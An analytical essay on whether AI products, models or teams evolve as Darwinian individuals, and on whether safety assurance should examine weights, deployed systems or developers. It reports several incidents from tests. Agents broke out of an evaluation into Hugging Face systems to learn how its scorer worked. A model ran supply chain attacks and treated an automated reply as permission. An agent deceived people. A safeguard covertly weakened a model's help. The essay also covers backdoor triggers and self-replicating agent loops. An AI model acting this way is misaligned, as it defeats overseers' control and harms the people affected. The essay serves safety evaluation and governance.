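Suppose a company publishes a coding agent called Alder and lets anyone reuse its code. The repository contains an orchestrator prompt, four subagent definitions, some tools and a rule that agents must ask before deleting files. Three programmers copy it, rewrite the prompt for game developers, replace two of the subagents and sell the result as Birch.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from an everyday idea of reproduction, in which specific existing individuals are the main cause of a new individual of broadly the same kind. Birch qualifies as Alder's offspring because it has its own customers and future, its makers copied Alder, and both are coding agents. A payment form that Alder writes for a customer is an artefact, not an offspring. But a product's artefact can also be part of its successor, as when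 Cursor's agents helped to write the interface of Grok Build.

Copying can count as reproduction even when a computer does it. In Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A program combines the two sequences, and a laboratory builds the resulting genome and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the child is the couple's offspring, because structure in the parents led indirectly to similar structure in the child.

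Copying also changes how common a trait is in the market. Suppose Alder's only competitor is Cedar, which deletes files without asking. Other teams copy Alder six times and Cedar twice, and five of Alder's six copies keep the rule about asking. The share of products with the rule rises from 50% (one of two) to 60% (six of ten). This is selection for asking if teams chose Alder because of the rule, but if they chose it for its generous licence, the rule spread as a by-product.

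If Alder and Cedar had only released new versions, there would still be two products, one with the rule and one without, however many customers each had. A version update is usually closer to growth than to reproduction, though Godfrey-Smith doesn't draw a sharp line between them. A strawberry plant sends out runners that become new plants, and some botanists count these as growth of the original. He replies that if such plants vary, produce different numbers of further plants and pass on their differences, Darwinian change can occur, whatever the process is called. By that standard, an update becomes reproduction when one version leaves two successors. For example, Alder's maker could split it into editions for hobbyists and banks, each developed by a separate team.

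Installations are a poor alternative way to count offspring, even though thousands of companies might run Alder. If a bank customises its prompts, the next customer still receives the standard version from Alder's maker, so the bank's installation has a parent but no offspring.

It is less clear whether Birch inherited Alder's models. If both products rent a model from an outside supplier, the programmers copied only the harness and had to obtain the model separately. If the repository they copied included open weights, they copied the model too. Lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae, reproduce in both ways. The fungus may release spores by itself, which form a new lichen only if they meet suitable algae, and some lichens shed fragments that contain both partners.

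People can reproduce a composite reliably if they copy its parts together. The champagne grape Pinot Meunier has an outer cell layer with a mutation that its inner layers lack. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years, and each cutting carries all the layers. An outer cell in a French vine is therefore more closely related to an outer cell in a New Zealand vine than to the inner cells beside it. Similarly, if people copied a team's weights, prompts and tools together, each part would be more closely related to its counterpart in another copy than to the other parts of its own team.

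### Models that serve many rivals

The strongest objection to treating products as Darwinian individuals is that suppliers sell the same models to many competing products, so the copying of a model is not tied to any one product's success. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar arrangement in animals. People pick up many of their gut microbes from their surroundings. He concludes that a person and these microbes may together be an organism without being a Darwinian individual, because each partner has its own line of descent and the combination forms anew in every generation.

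A small formula shows how loose the tie can be. Let s be the proportion of a model's use that comes from one product, and r the proportion of that use that would move to other products running the same model if the product closed. The model then loses

s × (1 − r)

of its use. If the product accounts for 5% of the model's use and 60% of that would move, the model loses only 2%. When an animal dies, by contrast, nearly all its cells die with it. Even while it lives, a skin cell that outgrows its neighbours gains little in the long run, because only eggs and sperm lead to the next generation. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of independent evolution "de-Darwinizing". A model that gains customers through twenty competing products has undergone nothing of the kind.

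One reply is that a company can train a subagent model and offer it only inside its own product. Then s is 100% and r is zero, so closing the product ends all use of the model. Cursor's Composer 2 would fit this description if it were available only in the editor, although Kimi K2.5, the model it descends from, is also used outside Cursor. But the company can reverse its decision to keep a model exclusive, and the model retains everything it needs to run somewhere else. Mitochondria, by contrast, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone, because they have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus.

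Joint training is a better reply because it can change the parts themselves. A subagent that trains with one orchestrator may come to rely on how that orchestrator gives instructions and do worse with others. Researchers could test this by pairing jointly trained subagents and subagents trained alone with an unfamiliar orchestrator, then comparing how much each group's performance drops. A much larger drop for the jointly trained subagents would mean they had lost some of their ability to succeed outside the team.

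The published systems give this reply mixed support. The subagents' weights stayed fixed in Kimi's swarm, so training cannot have made them dependent on their orchestrator. In MATPO, the roles share weights, so copying a single file copies much of the team. The roles stay together because they are the same model, which is a reason to treat the checkpoint as the individual.

The fifth premise is therefore false for teams that rent widely sold models, and at best partly true for teams with exclusive or jointly trained ones. Someone who copies a product usually reproduces the harness, with its prompts and subagent definitions, rather than the whole team. The whole team is an interactor, a term Godfrey-Smith thinks may suit combinations that recur without reproducing as units. Selection can still favor harnesses whose teams do well, much as it favors acacias whose ants guard them well.

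### The firm, the model family, or nothing at all

One rival view treats the firm as the individual and its products as traits. In support of this view, OpenAI carried on after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a firm can use the income from one product to build another. But an animal cannot sell its traits, whereas Cursor and Windsurf's editor both went to new owners. Another problem is that businesses, according to Rainey, vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. That seems slightly too strong, since some of the carmakers Klepper studied and the law firms Phillips studied did leave offspring, but the evidence that AI laboratories pass on particular practices is still weak.

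Another view treats the model family as the Darwinian individual. Descent is clearer in a family, and customers seemed to stay within one when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor. But a family is a lineage, and selection acts on the members of a population, which for a model family are its checkpoints. Open checkpoints multiply (the Granite 3.1 family has 147 models), while closed families more often replace one checkpoint with the next. Rainey describes current AI systems as "persistence without descent", because retraining improves them without producing offspring. That description fits ChatGPT, as a continuing service, much better than it fits the family trees on Hugging Face.

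Theories of AI evolution do not settle the choice between models and products. Müller and colleagues propose treating model variants as genetic material. This makes the weights replicators but does not specify which interactor determines how widely people copy them. Lo and Zhao define the heritable material as "model or agent configurations", which includes both checkpoints and harnesses.

Dependence on people for copying is a weak reason to reject every level, though the strongest sceptics cite both this and human design. Viruses depend entirely on the cells they infect to copy them, and every Red Delicious apple tree descends from a single tree in Iowa because growers kept propagating it. Even Boudry and Friederich, who regard AI systems as domesticated, accept that these systems meet Lewontin's conditions.

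The point about design is more serious. If Birch's makers rewrite almost everything, its features will reflect what they wanted and owe little to Alder. Selection among parents then has little lasting effect, because a parent's traits do little to predict its offspring's. Rainey concedes that the blurred boundary between evolution and design makes it hard to say what counts as reproduction in AI. Researchers could at least measure the resemblance by comparing copies with their parents and with unrelated agents released in the same year. The comparison would use traits that the copiers had no particular reason to keep, such as the order in which subagents run. If copies resembled their parents no more than they resembled unrelated agents, the sceptics would be right about those products.

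### Several individuals at once

Some AI safety researchers doubt that there has to be one answer to what counts as an individual AI. They draw an analogy to Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. A forester can count each trunk as an individual, because felling one leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is one individual by its genes and roots. In the same way, a conversation, a character, a set of weights and a model family can each be the right unit for some purpose.

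Suppose 1,000 customers are using a product in which one orchestrator and four subagents run on two checkpoints. There is one AI system if we count products, two if we count checkpoints, five if we count roles, and 5,000 if we count running agents. Each count is correct, but where we draw the boundaries matters in practice because agents in two competing products may share weights and therefore behave more alike than two agents on the same team that run on different models.

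Evolutionary biology also allows Darwinian individuals at several levels at once. Genes, cells and people all qualify, and a person's reproduction includes the reproduction of cells. But a level qualifies only if it reproduces with heredity, which for AI depends on what people copy. A conversation may be the right unit for asking whether an AI kept a promise, even if it leaves no offspring.

### How whole teams could begin to reproduce

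An outside process can make a group reproduce before its members have evolved a way to reproduce together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with red and green bacteria that differed only in their fluorescent protein. Researchers put equal mixtures of red and green cells in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest.

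When the researchers chose communities at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an even mixture, both kinds persisted. The communities varied, left offspring and passed on some of their composition, but only because the researchers kept moving samples between wells. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. He expects continued selection to favour cells whose interactions recreate the mixture more reliably. Bourrat develops this idea in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, describing how properties that the environment first imposes on a collective later become its own.

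A company could treat teams of agents in much the same way. For example, a tax advice company might run a separate team in each of 60 towns, with its own prompts, memory and customised weights. Every year it closes the 30 least profitable teams and replaces each with a complete copy of a better one. The teams would be Darwinian individuals within that company, because it would copy or discard all the parts of a team together. Prompts would stay with the weights they suited, so selection could favour the combination. If the company replaced only the prompts and rented the same model for every town, selection would act on the prompts alone.

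Rainey's 2026 paper extends this possibility to whole businesses. If a business encoded its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a descendant organisation that resembled its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced such descendants most reliably. Rainey expects that people would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the system's routines.

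Rainey calls the analysis speculative and warns that people could start such a merger and end up in the subordinate role. The archaeon and the bacterium that merged to form the complex cell ended up in unequal roles, as the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterium to the mitochondria. A franchise chain already copies its manual and brand into new towns, but each branch still has to find a manager with the experience to interpret them. A portable team of agents could arrive with that experience already in its memory.

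## Whether alignment assurance should examine weights, deployed systems or developers

Anyone judging whether an AI product is safe must first decide whether to examine the model's weights, the finished product or the company that trained the model. Alignment assurance is evidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, show why the claim must specify the use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Safety engineers therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment.

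General-purpose models fit this practice badly because developers sell them for almost any use. Carmakers have faced a smaller version of this problem when analysing a component without knowing which vehicle would use it. The same type of electric motor might drive each wheel separately or only the rear axle, and McDermid and colleagues found that covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design.

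Safeguards also operate at several levels. OpenAI describes its safeguards as refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests) in the surrounding system, and offline detection of abuse. The refusals depend on the weights, the classifiers on the product, and the detection largely on the company.

| What examiners check | Main evidence | What they can miss |
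|---|---|---|
| Weights | One checkpoint's answers and internal activity in many situations | Faults in a product's tools, permissions and data |
| Deployed system | The complete product at work in its intended use | Rare faults, and dangers that arise before release |
| Developer | Training records, security, release decisions | Faults that sound procedures failed to catch |

### The case for examining weights

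One checkpoint can run inside thousands of products, so a single defect can make them all fail at once, which engineers call a common cause failure. Product makers may also be unable to find the defect. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes attacks in which someone plants text in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves after a later trigger. A bank could test its chatbot for months without producing the trigger. The model's developer can search the training data, study the model's internal activity and compare earlier checkpoints.

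An early check is more urgent when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer cannot recall published weights, whereas a product maker can withdraw a faulty tool overnight. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its filters or train away its refusals. Before publishing the weights, the developer should therefore test them as if every outside safeguard were missing.

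But a test of the weights also depends on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. When testers report that a model cannot do something dangerous, they have shown only that it failed with the tools, prompts and budget they gave it.

### The case for examining deployed systems

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about safety make no sense without a specified context. Suppose a user asks for an email that tells a colleague a deadline is near and links to the details. The email could be an honest reminder or a phishing attack, depending on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also favour monitoring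 accounts, because hundreds of requests from one customer reveal more than any single request.

They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model games its measure of success. They also name exceptions within misuse, such as memorised copyrighted text, which is a problem whoever asks for it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Given the exceptions, the two sides are fairly close on misuse. They could disagree more when the model itself has a bad tendency. A model inclined to deceive its users keeps that inclination in both a tax product and a tutoring product, although the product affects how much damage it can do.

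Some faults exist only in a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found two security flaws in the product, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of its other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Someone who tested only the model would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional software tester might have dismissed them as harmless.

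A check of the finished product can also come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that many proposed rules fail to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

### The case for examining developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI firms with banks. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The safety of an AI product also depends on what its developer does after release, such as watching for new attacks.

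Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a research secret, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that each pose a tolerable risk alone may be dangerous together if one is a capable agent and the other has hazardous knowledge that the agent lacks. Only an examiner who looks at the whole company is likely to notice that it has both.

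Rules about models must also define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune, combine and scaffold models, so a broad definition would require paperwork for every small adjustment, while a narrow one could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that developers report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they have found, and report major decisions in between. They warn against a law that applies only to models with known dangerous traits, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those traits.

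A company might try to escape such a law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognize this tactic because there are so few frontier developers. They have no good answer to the problem that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller firms' models. The spending threshold would also exempt most companies that build products on rented models, so if a start-up removed the approval step from its own agent, an auditor visiting the model's developer would not see the change.

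An audit of procedures is weaker evidence about any particular model. A developer with good tests, honest managers and secure servers may still release a checkpoint with a fault that nobody thought to test for. But when a developer blocks a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders learn something about its procedures that they could not learn from the models on sale.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

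Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Comparing the two is close to a swap test for safety, because the weights stay fixed while the product around them changes.

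The safeguards affect ordinary work too. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line coding test, were 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

A safeguard can also bring in another model. When filters flagged a request to the earlier Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). According to paddo's account of the 5.1 system card, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, an examiner who tested only the new weights would have found none of those weaknesses, although customers were exposed to them.

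Anthropic tested the Mythos configuration to measure underlying abilities and the Fable configuration to measure what ordinary customers encounter. Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it handled them better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A company that uses the model through Anthropic's API with its own system prompt cannot assume the same improvement.

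### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, inside a simulation and with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment.

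Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a product where a person answered these requests, some of the attacks might not have gone ahead. The same weights could therefore be considerably safer in one product than in another, even if neither used classifiers.

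The 29.2% does not estimate how often customers' copies of Astra attack anyone. Describing other tests with the classifiers off, AISI says it removes them to measure what a model can do, and that these conditions do not reflect how the public uses frontier models. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI reports a more favourable result from its own simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. AISI used earlier incidents to find situations in which models might misbehave, whereas OpenAI sampled everyday work. A company buying a coding assistant needs both kinds of evidence, since the rate of misbehaviour in everyday work can fall while behaviour under pressure gets worse.

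In December, AISI published a test of ability rather than inclination. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the test: the network was small, no human defenders responded, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the product, but the result also shows what the models could do without those safeguards if somebody steals the weights or gets past the filters.

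The environment can also contribute to bad behaviour. In July, an agent in another AISI test tried to deceive real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI concluded its own design choices had partly enabled this. Misconfigurations had sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve a task within its scope. Retraining the model or repairing the test could each have reduced the risk, so blaming the weights for the whole failure would be misleading.

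### Hugging Face and groups of agents

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

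An examiner who ran one agent at a time could not have observed this coordination, because a single agent has no other agent to exchange messages with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had warned in 2025 that developers test systems in isolation, and that groups of agents could acquire dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has.

Running many agents can also turn a small risk into a large one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of a test environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can tell the others. A test of 100 isolated agents would probably find no escape, and it would not measure what happens after one agent shares its discovery.

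The Hugging Face attack involved the weights, the deployed system and the developer. The weights gave the agents their abilities and inclinations, the shared board let them coordinate, and OpenAI decided how many to run and how to contain them. A check of OpenAI's commercial products would have missed the attack because it happened inside the company.

### Legal duties at each level

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and if a model poses systemic risk, they must also evaluate it and reduce that risk. The duties for AI systems depend on how they are used. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model will have to assess the tool, and assess it again after any substantial modification. The model's developer remains responsible for the model.

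American states have focused on developers. Three have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group ARI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of large developers. The state and EU approaches overlap in practice, since Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

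In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Each would have to show that the run is acceptably safe, including in what the model can access during training. This would move the check to an earlier stage, which product rules do not cover.

ARI complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. If that is right, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own framework even though the framework is too weak, so checking the developer would be a poor substitute for testing what it has built.

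### Whether assurance belongs where selection acts

Harm can arise at a level where selection is not acting, so even if customers select products as wholes, it doesn't follow that examiners should check products as wholes. Suppose customers choose among 20 coding tools entirely by the quality of the editor, and all 20 run on the same checkpoint. Selection acts on the tools, but it can't act on a defect in the checkpoint, because selection requires differences between competitors and all 20 tools share the defect. Such a defect can also do the most damage, because it reaches every customer whichever tool wins.

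Selection can also undo a property that an examiner has already verified. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it documented a safeguard that would, in certain cases, make the model less useful for developing frontier AI without telling the user. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a strongly negative reaction led the company to reverse this within 48 hours and to switch such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then revised the system card and removed a note on the model's alignment under the earlier version of the safeguard.

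Users probably improved the product in that case, since they now know when they are getting a different model. But the same pressure can weaken a useful safeguard. Anthropic wrote at Fable 5's launch that its filters sometimes caught harmless requests and that it was working to reduce such errors as quickly as possible. A more accurate filter would satisfy customers without letting more dangerous requests through, but a looser one might satisfy them just as well, because most customers never make a dangerous request and can't tell the difference.

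Customers can become less safe on average even if no product changes after its check. Suppose 90% of customers use agents that ask before deleting files and 10% use agents that don't. The first group grows by 5% each quarter and the second by 15%. After three years, about 25% of customers use agents that delete without asking, though every product still behaves as its examiner reported.

Knowing where selection acts helps examiners decide what to check again, and how soon. Customers notice refusals, delays and requests for approval, so product makers have a reason to remove them. Safeguards that customers never notice face less of this pressure, although managers may still remove them to save money.

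### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Selection is more worrying if a system can copy and change itself. Rana and Singh want an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether the software around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. It would cover at least five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later instances.
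- It can vary these features, for example by rewriting them or merging models.
- Rewards, benchmarks, market performance or the need to avoid shutdown favour some variants.
- It has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or company workflows.

Many commercial coding agents already start subagents, keep notes, edit their instructions, compete for customers and run commands, but engineers usually decide which changes enter the next version. A checklist that counted these five properties separately would give an ordinary product about the same score as an agent that rewrites itself and launches the new version unsupervised. Assessors have to establish whether the whole loop from one version to the next can run without a person approving any step.

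Rana and Singh would allow release only under conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and the ability to revoke every variant. These conditions are mostly prohibitions and do not specify how much persistence or variation is too much. Their proposal for lineage records is easier to apply. Developers of high-impact agents would record the descent of prompts, memories, tools, model merges and deployment settings. The records would be useful even if nothing evolved, because an examiner who found a defect in one component could trace which products had inherited it.

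### One model in 1,000 products

Checking every product is expensive because there are so many. Suppose 1,000 products use the same model, and there is a 5% chance that its weights have a serious defect that affects all of them. Each product also has a separate 2% chance of a defect caused by its own tools. A check finds 80% of the defects it covers, and developers fix whatever it finds.

| Source of the defect | Expected cases without checks | Checks needed to cover all products | Expected cases after those checks |
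|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Products' own tools | 20 | 1,000 | 4 |

Checking the weights once prevents 40 expected cases, while checking one product's tools prevents 0.016, so the weights clearly come first. But 30 expected cases remain after that check, and 20 of them come from tools, which further study of the weights cannot prevent.

The risks also differ in ways the averages don't show. Defects from tools will usually affect between 11 and 29 products, whereas a defect in the weights affects either none or all 1,000. A regulator who fears that all the products will fail at once will give the weights even more priority than the averages suggest.

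Examiners who can't check all 1,000 products might take a random sample of 50. If all 50 passed a perfect check, the examiners could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of the products were defective, so nearly 60 could still have defects. They would do better to start with products that have many users and extensive permissions. An agent that can move money needs checking before one that suggests recipes, even if both are equally likely to be defective.

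Checks of complete products may also reveal a defect in the weights. If each check had an independent 1% chance of finding the defect, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of finding it. But examiners who all use the same test questions will tend to miss the same defect, so their hundredth check may add almost nothing. Using different methods therefore helps more here than checking additional products.

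Defects that arise only when a model is combined with other software are harder to find. A model may sometimes follow instructions hidden in a document, which does little harm until a product lets it send email. The email tool may pass its own test. Finding this defect requires running the model and the tool together, so certifying each one separately would not be enough.

### Which changes should trigger a new check

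The definition of assurance suggests how to decide when evidence is out of date. Suppose an examiner concludes that a certain checkpoint, with specified tools, permissions and filters, behaves acceptably when accountants use it to prepare tax returns. If any of these conditions changes, including the users or the task, the examiner has to repeat the parts of the check that relied on it and can keep the rest.

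| Change | Weights | Deployed system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed weights | Repeat | Repeat | Keep |
| Different fallback model, or more requests sent to it | Check the fallback model if nobody has | Repeat | Keep |
| New tool, wider permissions, changed filter or approval step | Keep | Repeat | Keep |
| New use, or many more interacting agents | Test any ability not covered before | Repeat | Keep |
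| New owner, release rule or monitoring team | Keep | Repeat if the safety case relied on them | Repeat |
| Incident or new method of attack | Repeat the tests now in doubt | Repeat the tests now in doubt | Repeat if procedures failed |

The last row covers cases in which new information emerges but the product hasn't changed. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such disclosures can weaken the evidence of alignment for models already on sale as well as for the next one.

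Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a full check after every small adjustment would be unworkable, but the risks of small adjustments add up. If each has a 1% chance of introducing a defect, 20 of them have an 18% chance of introducing at least one. A product therefore needs checks on a regular schedule as well as after major changes. The scheduled checks should be more frequent when customers are pressing for fewer refusals or approvals, and when use of the product is growing quickly.

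Some products may soon change without a new release. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during a continuous run. An examiner's approval of such a system could be out of date within hours. The developer would have to freeze the parts the safety case relies on, or limit what the agent can change and have the examiner test the system at those limits.
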